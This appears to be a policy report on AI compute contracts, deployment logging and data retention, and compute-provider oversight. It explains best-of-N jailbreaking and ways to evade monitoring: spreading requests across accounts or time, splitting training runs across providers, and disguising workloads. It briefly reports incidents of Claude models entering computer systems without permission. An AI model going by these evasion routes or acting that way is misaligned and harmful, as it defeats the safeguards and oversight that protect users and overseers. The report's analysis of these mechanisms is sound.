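| Situation | Provider could get elsewhere | Developer's alternative | Gain to share | Price | Developer keeps |
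|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 10 | 30 | 75 | 25 |
| Shortage raises rents | 80 | 10 | 10 | 85 | 15 |
| Developer can use a second type of chip | 60 | 30 | 10 | 65 | 35 |
| Both at once | 80 | 30 | None | No deal | 30 |
| Rents fall | 40 | 10 | 50 | 65 | 35 |

When both things happen at once, the developer and the supplier have no gain left to split. The supplier sells the machines to whoever pays 80, and the developer uses its second type of chip.

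In practice, a shortage is likely to both raise rents and leave the developer's alternative supplier short of chips. If rents rise to 80 and the value of the developer's alternative falls from 10 to zero, the price is 90. Being able to use a second type of chip helps the developer only if someone has those chips available.

The example also shows why a developer might want a contract that it can't cancel. Suppose the two sides have agreed on 75 for several years, and a shortage then raises rents to 80. A provider that can't cancel must keep supplying at 75, but one with a 90-day exit can give notice and ask for 85. If rents fall to 40 instead, a developer with the exit can get the price down to 65, while one with a minimum-spend commitment keeps paying 75. Anthropic's contracts with the three clouds protect it from being cut off or outbid, so long as they also fix the price, but leave it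 exposed if demand for AI disappoints. Its contract with SpaceX protects it if demand disappoints, but leaves it exposed to being cut off or outbid.

### Testing the example against the shortage

Computing power has been scarce for years. In late 2023 developers reported waiting months to rent AI chips from the big clouds, and Amazon said in October 2024 that almost everybody had less capacity than demand. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute" and that TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand. Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving late.

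In the example, suppliers would charge more under these conditions, and Anthropic's latest results loosely fit that prediction. Its compute and infrastructure costs rose by about 77% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, to $9.86 billion, while revenue rose by about 47%. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to about $1.72. Anthropic linked the second-quarter figure to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Over the same period, an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes this change to $5 billion of computing power bought at short notice.

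A developer that needs machines next month has only a poor alternative to its supplier's terms, so it should expect to pay more. But Anthropic's computing bills don't show whether it paid more per chip. It may simply have rented many more machines, some of them before the customers arrived. Anthropic warns investors that renting ahead of demand may shrink its margins. Large customers negotiate their rates privately, so most of the figures that would show whether urgent buyers pay more aren't public.

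The documents that FTC staff read from the earlier shortage fit the example less well. One cloud company complained that a few big customers were taking an outsized share of its scarce chips at steep discounts, and hoarding as a result. Scarcity alone should have ended those discounts, so these customers were probably offering something the example leaves out. A customer that commits to years of spending spares the provider the risk of idle machines, and a partner the provider has invested in also gives it shares and knowledge.

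The shortage of AI computing capacity strengthened suppliers' position against small developers much more clearly than against OpenAI or Anthropic. A cloud company wrote in 2023 that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed capacity in bursts and couldn't sign long contracts. One developer told reporters that it was impossible to get access to AI servers without an existing contract or payment in advance.

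The FTC staff thought that a cloud company might restrict developers other than its partner, and Anthropic warns that what cloud companies know about its business could influence how much capacity they allocate to it. These statements are a reason to check whether cloud companies also held back capacity from the large developers, but they describe only what a supplier could do and don't prove that any did so.

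Anthropic has tried to improve its alternatives to any one supplier by running Claude on four families of chips: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD chips. InfoCom reported, citing an unnamed person who knew Anthropic's plans, that each dollar of compute went further this way than for developers tied to one supplier. That is plausible, although such a person has good reason to say it. Anthropic's own prospectus says that moving work between providers would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its use of compute less efficient. Its alternative is therefore worth something like 30 only for work it has already adapted to the other chips.

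Amazon and Google used to offer their chips only through their own clouds, so a developer that left the cloud also had to give up the chip. Google is loosening this restriction by selling TPUs to other companies' data centres. Anthropic is also leasing chips directly and housing them in data centres that others run for it, so it can negotiate separately over the building and the hardware. The largest of these arrangements, $161.2 billion of equipment leases connected with the chip designer Broadcom, binds both sides unless one defaults.

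How Anthropic uses its computing capacity matters to the hospital as much as what Anthropic pays for it. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, and that training, research and internal use took most of the rest. Anthropic treats all its compute as one shared pool, so if it lost a supplier, it could in principle move machines from research to keep producing the hospital's discharge letters, but this would delay its next model. It doesn't disclose how it would make that choice.

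### Investor, shop and rival

Anthropic made 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 through the companies that supply its computing power, up from 11% in 2023. These figures come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, a Bloomberg report on the first public filing. In these sales, a customer buys Claude through an existing cloud account, and the cloud company collects the bill, keeps a fee and passes on the rest.

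Reuters calculated in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar of Anthropic sales they handled in 2025. Their share may have risen since. Anthropic's fees to sales partners grew by $2.7 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, when sales through the three cloud providers came to about $7.8 billion. If the cloud providers had received all of that increase, they would have kept about 35 cents per dollar. Other partners received part of the money, so the true figure could be much lower.

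Amazon and Google also collect payments from some of Anthropic's customers. At the end of 2025 they were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic, and Anthropic warns that a dispute or delay could leave it short of cash. It also sees advantages in the arrangement, since the cloud companies' sales staff reach customers faster than it could on its own.

A supplier that sells a developer's product learns what the product earns. The prospectus says that the clouds have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", and in the worked example such knowledge could get a provider more money. The provider would accept 65 if it believed the developer's alternative was worth 30, but could hold out for 75 if it knew the alternative was worth only 10.

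The price rises further if the provider competes with the developer. If refusing the developer would earn the provider's own model an extra 10, the provider's outside option rises from 60 to 70 and the price from 75 to 80. Sales fees have the opposite effect, because a cloud company that denied Claude capacity would lose its cut of Claude's sales. If that loss were also 10, the price would return to 75. SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic through Grok, isn't one of the three clouds through which Anthropic reports these sales.

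Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic only slightly reduce their incentive to charge it more. Bloomberg calculates that Amazon holds roughly 9% of Anthropic and Google at least 6.6%. If Amazon charged Anthropic an extra dollar, its stake would lose about nine cents in value, leaving it about 91 cents ahead. Bloomberg puts Amazon's investment at about $18 billion, while Mint's *Explained* puts it at $13 billion. Amazon's stake is capped at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, but each investor can waive its own cap.

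Neither partner can control Anthropic through shareholder votes. Most of the partners' shares carry no votes, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can elect a majority of the board. Amazon has no board seat or board observer.

The suppliers have further influence through money they have promised but not yet paid. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in three steps as Anthropic reaches set amounts of computing capacity under their contracts. Google has offered up to $20 billion more. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, a newsletter article with a bot as co-author, reads the filing as making Google's money conditional on revenue targets and on terms in certain compute agreements with other companies. According to the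 same article, Amazon can recover $6.2 billion of older loans by withholding money it owes Anthropic for other business. If these readings are right, a dispute over compute could also affect Anthropic's financing and sales income, unlike a dispute with an ordinary landlord.

### What the suppliers stand to lose

Cloud companies also need the developers. FTC staff found that one cloud company worried about falling behind if it waited for its own models to mature, and one saw its partnership as a way to stop a leading developer from training only on a competitor's chips. Developers also helped design those chips. Anthropic's success also raises its investors' reported earnings. Amazon reported a gain of $12.3 billion in a single quarter, mainly from its Anthropic shares, according to capefearadvisors.

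A few developers also account for a large part of the orders that justify new data centres. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon equals about 19% of the $578 billion backlog (contracted future sales) that Amazon's cloud division reported at the end of September. Losing that commitment would hurt Amazon, but about four fifths of the backlog would remain. Anthropic would find it far harder to replace Amazon's chips and data centres. By Emerson's measure, the advantage lies with the less dependent side, which here is Amazon.

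Cloud providers' advantage depends on being able to rent their machines to someone else. One company used this reasoning when it concluded internally that it had little to lose, and the reasoning is probably sound when a single customer fails in a busy market. It would be much weaker if overall demand for AI fell short, because every provider would be looking for customers at once. Some machines would also be hard to rent to anyone else. Microsoft built a supercomputer solely for OpenAI's training, and FTC staff thought other developers might struggle to adapt their models to it. Amazon has a data-centre campus, Rainier, dedicated to Anthropic.

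In such a slump, a supplier with a minimum-spend commitment could collect only what the customer was able to pay. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once everything is running. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $68 billion at an annual rate. If its sales stopped growing, the suppliers would have to choose between enforcing the contracts and keeping their customer in business, so Anthropic could ask for easier terms even on contracts it has no right to cancel.

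SpaceX would find it harder than the big clouds to absorb the loss of a major AI customer. It attributed 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue to a single unnamed customer, which a person familiar with the matter identified to Bloomberg as Anthropic. From early 2027 that customer can leave on 90 days' notice. According to an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts, which circulated on X on 11 November, the arrangement would not run beyond mid-2027. Elon Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite to happen. He may be willing, since SpaceX could use the chips to train Grok, but with a third of its revenue at stake, SpaceX would have good reason to claim this even if it were untrue. Neither company has reported giving notice.

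## Who can see what a deployed AI system does?

The contracts that allocate computing power also determine who may read the text the machines process. If the hospital's assistant began to leave allergies out of discharge letters, several companies would each have part of the evidence. The data centre's operator would know how heavily its chips had been used, and the software firm would have the instructions it added to each request. A pharmacist who happened to know the patient might be the only person to notice the mistake.

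### Five kinds of evidence

Computing use (which account ran how many chips, and for how long) reveals the least about what an AI system does, because a correct letter and a dangerous one take about the same amount of computing to produce. Prompts and outputs reveal more, and many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Agents leave a record of their tool actions as well, which are the requests they send to other software, such as an order to a pharmacy. The results in the world are another source of evidence.

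In the table, "default" means a party sees the evidence under standard terms, and "by agreement" means somebody has to grant access first.

| Party | Computing use | Prompts and outputs | Written reasoning | Tool actions | Effects in the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute provider | Default | No, unless it also runs the platform | No, with the same exception | No, with the same exception | No |
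| Hosting platform | Default | Its systems handle the text by default; its staff may read it only in certain cases | As for outputs | Default for tools it runs itself | No |
| Developer | Default on its own interface | Default on its own interface and on Microsoft Foundry; not on Bedrock | Default where it runs the model | What the model requests and is told, where the developer sees the text | Only if somebody reports them |
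| Deployer | Its own usage and bill | Default | Part of it, or a summary | Default for its own tools | Default within its own organisation |
| Outside evaluator | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement, or from public reports |

Suppliers write their retention rules around prompts and outputs, so the columns for reasoning and tool actions rest partly on inference.

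The developer of an AI system may be able to see a great many of its runs, but sees hardly any of their effects. A hospital that uses the system sees the effects of its own runs, which are few. An outside evaluator, such as a research institute or an auditor, sees only what the developer or the hospital agrees to show it, and has to request records before the holder deletes them.

Using agents spreads the evidence of what a system did across more companies. OpenAI warns customers that when a model sends data to another company's tool, that company's retention policy applies. The firm that runs the hospital's booking system would therefore have its own record of what the agent did. OpenAI also keeps the working state of agents on its agent interface until the customer deletes it. The no-storage option it offers for simpler requests is not available for these agents.

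A deployer that wants a full record of what its AI system does usually has to make one itself. The audit logs OpenAI gives customers cover administrative events, such as a new user or a changed access key, but not prompts or answers.

### What each platform keeps

Many companies buy AI services under zero data retention, meaning the supplier does not store prompts or outputs after answering. The supplier may still run each request through classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as harmless and dangerous. Even for customers with zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, advises buyers to ask whether "zero" also covers metadata, telemetry and safety signals.

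The next table shows the position of a customer without a special exemption. It combines documentation from November 2026 with mid-year accounts of Foundry, Microsoft's hosting platform.

| Route to the model | Usual arrangement | Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon stores nothing from Claude Opus 4.8, and flagged text from most OpenAI models for up to 30 days | Amazon keeps all text for up to 30 days and may read it; Anthropic receives none |
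| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic processes the text; zero retention available | 30 days, set separately for each Azure subscription |
| Google Cloud | The customer's existing settings | 30 days, inside Google's cloud |
| Anthropic's own interface | The customer's existing agreement, which may be zero retention | Anthropic keeps all text for 30 days |
| OpenAI's own interface | OpenAI keeps abuse logs for up to 30 days; zero retention if it approves | Not offered |

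Two AWS pages differ on which Fable traffic humans may review. One limits review to text that a classifier has flagged, while the other allows review of any request. Amazon stores the text in the region that processed the request, so a hospital that must keep patient records in one country has to prevent Amazon from routing its requests to other countries.

On Foundry, Microsoft handles logins and billing, while Anthropic processes the text. Claude runs inside Azure, Microsoft's cloud, but Microsoft says Anthropic operates the inference and is the data processor, the legal term for a company that handles personal data on another's behalf. Microsoft is the data processor for models it hosts itself. Customers can find this division confusing. In *Clarification Need*, Meyer (2026) asked on Microsoft's help forum what data Anthropic kept, and whether Anthropic's own policy or its contract with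 Microsoft applied.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had extra safeguards, but only approved partners could use Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, prompts and outputs from both versions had to be kept for 30 days on every platform. "Covered models" is Anthropic's name for models powerful enough to fall under this rule.

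The rule overrode zero-retention agreements that customers had already negotiated. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) told clients that customers could not opt out. Customers could protect their other work by confining the new models to a separate workspace, but anything they sent to Fable 5 was stored.

Bedrock customers had the most to lose, because AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* had assured them that Amazon neither stored their text nor shared it with model developers. Fable 5's launch terms reversed this by having Amazon pass the text to Anthropic. AWS warned in its launch post that the data would leave Amazon's "data and security boundary". Both models were suspended three days later, and the rule still applied when the suspension ended.

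Anthropic's reason was that some misuse shows only across many requests. Its main example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request and hopes that one gets through. Suppose a classifier stops 499 out of every 500 such versions. A single attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is

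$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{500}\right)^{500} \approx 0.63$$

or 63%. A classifier that judges each request alone has no way to connect them. A stored log would show that one customer had asked for the same thing 500 times.

A simple count of refusals would catch that attacker without storing any text. A better argument for keeping everything than best-of-N jailbreaking comes from an example given by Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A classifier might reasonably let each question pass. Stolen access keys are a similar problem, because a thief's requests may each look ordinary.

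These examples justify keeping text for a while, but not for 30 days in particular. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic has never claimed that detection requires exactly 30 days. An attacker who spread the work over two months could outlast the retention period if no classifier flagged anything.

Anthropic has also limited who can read what it stores. By default, none of its staff can open a conversation. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system has flagged the text, and a log that they cannot alter records each access.

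### What customers objected to

Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued in a critique for Securosis that Bedrock's whole value was as a neutral intermediary between customers and developers. Without that neutrality, he wrote, Bedrock was Anthropic's own service "with fewer features".

Farris also noticed that Amazon and Anthropic gave different accounts of where the text was. Amazon said the text left Amazon's boundary, while Anthropic said text from Bedrock stayed in Amazon's cloud. He thought both could be true if Anthropic's reviewers read the text in Amazon's storage, but neither company had put a clear answer in writing. A hospital's lawyers could hardly approve an arrangement that the two suppliers described differently.

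He was angriest about the lack of warning. One command turned on sharing for a whole account, and anyone with the right access key could issue it. Amazon recorded such commands separately from other Bedrock activity, so a company's monitoring tools could easily miss them. Amazon had a way to block the setting across an organisation, but published the instructions only after the launch.

Farris also worried that Anthropic might have to hand over European customers' text under the CLOUD Act, an American law that lets US authorities demand data from US companies even when it is stored abroad. Amazon is an American company too, so its customers were already within the law's reach, but now there was a month of stored text to demand.

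Regulated firms had more immediate problems. In the comments that InfoQ collected, a German user called the rule a deal-breaker. Another user, who had health data, already had a business associate agreement with Amazon, the contract that US law requires before a supplier can handle patient records, and asked whether Anthropic would now have to sign one too. In July, InfoQ (2026) quoted a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, did not allow Claude on Foundry at all. The platform had no European data zone for Claude, and text that a safeguard flagged could leave Azure for review by Anthropic. These comments are anonymous, so they show what customers objected to but not how many objected.

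Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while offering the model to customers on Foundry. Reuters, citing The Verge, reported on 10 June that the limits applied while Microsoft's lawyers studied Anthropic's data retention rule. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* calls the restriction a temporary ban and reports that Anthropic can keep flagged text for up to two years. It says Microsoft feared that an investigation might expose its own or its customers' secrets to a rival. Microsoft tells customers in its guidance for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, that when a model requires retention, the model's provider, not Microsoft, controls the stored data.

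### Logs in the customer's own account

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". OpenAI did not adopt the rule, and on 19 August it previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which it describes in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated systems compare related requests, but the text stays either in storage the customer controls or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. When the systems find a risk, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the risk's category and severity.

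Thirteen days later Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. OpenAI's preview may have sped up the announcement, but Anthropic can't have designed the system in two weeks. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes work with more than 100 customers, including a group drawn from the largest US banks. In it, Anthropic concedes that many customers, especially in regulated industries, had found it difficult to use models with data retention.

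Under the new system, a customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account, under its own keys. Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons, or a stolen access key. It sends alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate them. Anthropic charges nothing, though the cloud provider bills for storage. As Help Net Security notes, the customer also has to find people to handle the alerts, and Anthropic does not say how long the window is.

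Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention, though on Bedrock this exemption ends on 31 December 2026. The retention requirement still stands for everyone else, although Willing's headline says that Anthropic "drops" it. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that the company extended the requirement to two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, and was still saying late that month that the new system "will roll out".

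The hospital would have trouble getting the exemption because the exemption covers a customer's own internal applications, and the software firm sells its assistant to others. Anthropic lets certain products offer zero retention to their own eligible business customers, on terms it negotiates with the seller. So the hospital would have to be eligible, and the software firm would have to have negotiated such terms. A large bank, by contrast, can make its case to Anthropic directly.

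By November, OpenAI had also reserved the right to withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers, with written notice. It may then store customers' text in encrypted logs that no person reads unless the law requires it. If OpenAI reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead keep flagged text and let its staff read it.

Customer-held logs may weaken the kind of detection Anthropic wanted. Anthropic says it needs to compare activity "across time and accounts", but an attacker could spread the work over accounts at ten companies. Anthropic does not explain in its announcement whether the software can compare one company's logs with another's. There is also a risk that flags sent only to the customer will reach the person misusing the model, whereas OpenAI at least gets a signal it can act on.

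Outside evaluators would also have a harder job if customers held the logs. After three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems without permission, Anthropic said it planned an independent review with METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Such a reviewer needs only Anthropic's consent to see logs that Anthropic holds, but may need consent from every customer that holds its own.

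### One fault in ten thousand

Pooled logs matter for ordinary faults as well as attacks. Suppose the assistant leaves out an allergy in one letter out of 10,000, at random, and the hospital produces 2,000 letters. The chance that it gets at least one faulty letter is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{2000} \approx 0.18$$

or about 18%. A developer that could see a million letters should expect 100 faulty ones.

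| Who looks | Letters | Expected faults | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital | 2,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
| A software firm with 15 such hospitals | 30,000 | 3 | 95% |
| The developer | 1,000,000 | 100 | Practically certain |

Five hundred such hospitals would produce a million letters. About 409 of them would never encounter the fault, and about 82 of the other 91 would encounter it only once. A hospital with a single bad letter would probably blame the doctor who signed it.

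Doctors may also read a faulty letter without recognising the fault. If they spot only one missing allergy in ten, the hospital's chance of finding the fault falls from 18% to about 2%. The developer could use software to search its million letters, but it would get false alarms. If the software catches 90% of the faulty letters and wrongly flags one good letter in 1,000, the developer gets 90 real cases and about 1,000 false ones, so someone has to read roughly twelve flagged letters to find each fault.

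Even a careful reader of the developer's log might miss a missing allergy. The prompt contains the notes that the software firm's product collected from the patient's record. If the product failed to collect the allergy, the letter matches its prompt and nothing in the log looks wrong. The pharmacist then has better evidence of the error, but only for a single case.

The calculation also assumes that faults occur at random. A fault that affects only children's records could appear every week at a children's hospital and never anywhere else. That hospital would find it sooner than estimated in the table, while the developer's overall rate might still be one in 10,000.

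Probably no one would search the stored letters for missing allergies. Amazon keeps Fable traffic for "automated offline abuse detection", and Anthropic could not search letters stored on Bedrock. According to Forrester, Anthropic promises to use retained data only for safety. Read broadly, "safety" could include a dangerous medical error, but Anthropic's examples are cyberattacks, biological weapons, stolen keys and agents that behave destructively. The 100 faulty letters could be stored for a month and then deleted without anyone having looked for them.

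### What a deployer has to take on trust

A deployer often can't read the model's full reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it showed users a summary and withheld the original text, partly for competitive reasons. Anthropic began to condense long passages of reasoning with Claude 4 in 2025. In sample code for Fable 5.1, AWS tells programmers that a response may include a "thinking block" before the answer. If the hospital's letter omitted an allergy, that block might show whether the model had overlooked it or judged it irrelevant, though a summary could easily leave this out. Even the full text would not prove which had happened, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what led to its answer.

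The developer's classifiers are even harder to inspect. Forrester describes them as a control that customers depend on but do not operate, because Anthropic decides what they cover and how sensitive they are. At launch, when Fable 5's safeguards judged a prompt harmful, Fable 5 passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Amazon said the subjects affected included health, cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic said prompts were passed on in fewer than 5% of sessions and that its cautious settings would sometimes catch harmless requests. These might well include a request to write a discharge letter for a patient who had been poisoned.

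The hospital could then receive a letter written by a model it had never tested. A Forrester article says users are told about the switch, but later refers to "silent model downgrades". Here the notice would reach the software firm's product first, and the doctor would see it only if the firm chose to display it. The firm can also check its bill for switches, because Amazon charges the older model's price for those answers, but it has no comparable way to find out what the classifiers missed.

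Some developers sell dated versions of a model, such as OpenAI's gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, so that the version a customer has tested is not replaced by an unannounced update. But the classifiers may still change while the dated name stays the same. The software firm could save 100 test cases and rerun them every week, which would expose a large change but probably not a rare fault. If the rate of missing allergies rose tenfold, to one in 1,000, each weekly test would have less than a 10% chance of catching one.

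The rules on who sees the text can change just as quietly. Bedrock customers who agreed in June to share data with Anthropic did so by choosing a setting called "provider_data_share". Amazon says it does not support such sharing "today", but the setting still exists, so customers who never changed it have still given a permission that Amazon isn't using. AWS recommends switching to the newer setting, and a cautious hospital would do so.

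The software firm might also switch to a different model. Forrester warns that any vendor can enable a model of this class overnight, before its customers have assessed it. The hospital's best protection is a contract that requires the firm to announce such changes in advance, but the firm can announce only the changes it knows about.

### What open-weight models reverse

If the software firm ran an open-weight model on its own machines, it would have nearly all the evidence that hosted services withhold. It could store every prompt, answer and tool request for as long as the law allowed, read the model's complete written reasoning, and record its internal calculations. The model would stay the same until the firm replaced it.

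The developer would see none of this. It could not spot an attacker who sent the same request 500 times, or discover that 91 hospitals had each received a strange letter. It could publish a corrected version, but could not make anyone install it. The classifiers on the developer's service would not protect the firm, which would have to choose and run its own.

If the firm rented an open-weight model from a hosting platform instead, the platform could in principle do the monitoring. Amazon monitors these models less than others. Its rule on retaining flagged text from OpenAI's models exempts the open-weight ones, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Amazon gives no reason, but one possibility is that monitoring would achieve little, because a user Amazon caught could download the same model and carry on elsewhere.

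Deployers could recover some of the lost overview by pooling their logs, but hospitals would need a lawful way to share patients' records. The software firm already handles all its customers' letters and receives their complaints, so it could compare what the model wrote with what went wrong afterwards, if its contracts with the hospitals let it keep the text.

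## Can compute providers police the AI work they host?

When a software firm runs an open-weight model on rented machines, the model's developer can't see how the firm uses it. The company that owns the machines still knows who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long, and it can switch the machines off. Some researchers therefore want governments to enforce rules through compute providers much as they do through banks, which must identify their customers, keep records and refuse certain transactions.

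### Four jobs for a compute provider

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues argue that compute providers should act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. They also assess how much of each role was possible with the technology of the time.

| Role | What the provider would do | What was feasible in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models and data from theft and attack | Enough against opportunistic thieves, too little against state-backed hackers |
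| Record keeper | Keep data on who used how much compute | Highly feasible, since providers already do this for billing |
| Verifier | Check the customer's identity, the type of job and the compute it used | Likely feasible for very large jobs; impossible for details of code or training data without reading them |
| Enforcer | Limit or cut off compute for customers who break the rules | Easy for a whole account; impossible for one particular model without reading the customer's code or data |

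A provider could do some of these jobs without the others. For example, it might keep records for years and hand them over only under a court order, or it might cut off a customer because the police found something that would never have shown up in its own records.

The proposal targets the few companies that build or run the most capable models. It leaves out services that offer ready-made models, such as Bedrock, where the operator knows which model is running because it runs the model itself. There is a serious gap in enforcement on plain rented machines. If a regulator banned a model, a provider could close the account of a customer it knew to be using it, but it couldn't search its data centres for other copies.

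### Telling training from inference

To find customers who might be training a large model, a provider would start with the bill, which records the type of chip, the number reserved and the hours. The provider can rule out most customers because they have rented far too little. For the rest, it can check how it connected the machines, since two groups of chips that can't exchange data can't easily take part in the same training run. It can then look at how the machines behave over time.

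The training column below follows Heim and colleagues. The inference column is what one would expect of a service that answers users' requests.

| Record | Large training run | Inference for many users | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and network ordered | Tens of thousands of chips (in 2024) on a fast network | Many smaller groups will do | Hardly at all |
| Chip use over time | Fairly constant | Rises and falls with demand | Yes, at a cost in efficiency |
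| Traffic between machines | Regular patterns, as the machines share out the work | Mostly within small groups | Yes, at a cost in efficiency |
| Traffic with the internet | Little | A steady stream of requests and answers | To some extent |

Six commercial providers said in interviews that they often collect such measurements already, to improve their services. A provider could also ask a customer to declare what the job is, compare the declaration with the measurements, and investigate if they don't match.

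Software can do part of the comparison. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that told apart ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy after training on a public collection of more than 3,000 jobs from a supercomputer at MIT. But researchers ran most of the jobs in such collections themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and real customers' jobs are more varied. Even 95% accuracy may not be good enough when a mistake means reporting an innocent company to a regulator. If 10 of a provider's 1,000 jobs were reportable and the software misjudged 5% of both the reportable jobs and the rest, it would flag nine or ten reportable jobs and about 50 others. This is a good reason to filter jobs by size first.

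Reinforcement learning, in which developers adjust a model according to how good its answers are, makes training harder to identify. The model generates a great deal of text while it trains, so parts of the work look like inference. Heim and colleagues warn more generally that workload patterns will change with new algorithms and hardware, so providers would have to keep updating their classifiers.

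A provider could not tell from any of these records what a model is for, what it writes or whether it harms anyone. A company could train one model to design medicines and another to design poisons on the same number of chips, with the same traffic between the chips. The October 2023 US executive order on AI had special reporting rules for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and usage records would not have helped enforce them.

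### Counting operations

Providers are on firmer ground when they estimate how much computing a job used. The calculation multiplies the number of chips $n$ by each chip's top speed $s$, by the share of that speed the job achieves on average (its utilisation, $u$), and by the time $t$. For 10,000 chips that can each perform $10^{15}$ operations per second, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), this gives

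$$C = n \times s \times u \times t = 10{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 7{,}776{,}000 \approx 3.1 \times 10^{25}$$

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The job in the example could have trained a model using three times that many. That is still well below the $10^{26}$ operations at which developers had to report to the US government under the 2023 order. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

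The provider knows the number of chips and the hours from the bill, and the top speed from the chip's specification. It has to assume the utilisation or measure it, using counters built into the chips, the flow of data to and from their memory, or, less precisely, their power consumption. If it assumes 100%, the customer could have done at most about $7.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations. This rules out a run of $10^{26}$ only if the provider knows that the customer didn't use a less precise number format in which the same chips ran twice as fast, which would double the limit.

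The assumed speed of each chip greatly affects how many chips a customer would need to reach a threshold. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching $10^{26}$ operations would take about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. Their figures imply a speed of about $6.3 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second for each chip. At the $10^{15}$ used above, about 38,000 chips would be enough. A law based on such thresholds would have to specify how to count operations, or a customer and its provider could disagree in good faith about whether a job was reportable.

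The customer may have used the total number of operations for one large training run, several small ones or answering users. Four equal training runs would each use about $7.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is below the European threshold. To distinguish these cases, the provider has to combine the count with the classification.

A customer who wanted to avoid attention could instead split a single run among several providers. Heim and colleagues think this would be difficult, because a new generation of models usually needs about ten times the compute of the last. If the threshold sits just above existing models, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each one. A smaller run would need fewer providers. The job in the example could stay under the European threshold with four, each renting out 2,500 chips. To notice the split, providers would have to pool their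 records, which their customers would dislike and competition authorities might forbid.

Fixed thresholds also become less selective as computing power grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. If all of them could work on one job at the speed and utilisation in the example, they would pass $10^{25}$ operations in about four hours. Heim and colleagues wanted regulators to keep re-evaluating the threshold, partly because better algorithms make powerful models cheaper to train. Without such updates, a scheme meant for a handful of companies would eventually cover many more.

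### Asking who the customer is

American policy has focused on who the customer is, which doesn't require anyone to classify the computing job. An executive order of January 2021 told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on users of rented infrastructure, in order to stop foreign hackers from hiding behind American servers. A 2023 order extended the policy to AI by requiring providers to report foreign customers who trained very large models.

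The department published a proposal covering both in January 2024. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024) explains that American providers would have needed a written programme for identifying their customers. According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, they would also have faced audits and possible criminal penalties, and the proposal defined their services broadly enough to include translating web addresses into numerical IP addresses.

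This differed from what Heim and colleagues had in mind. They wanted to check only customers with enough compute for the most advanced AI, but to include Americans, since a dangerous model could just as easily come from an American company. They also note that a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications had criticised the idea of checking every foreign customer as a poor defence against hackers and a burden on American providers.

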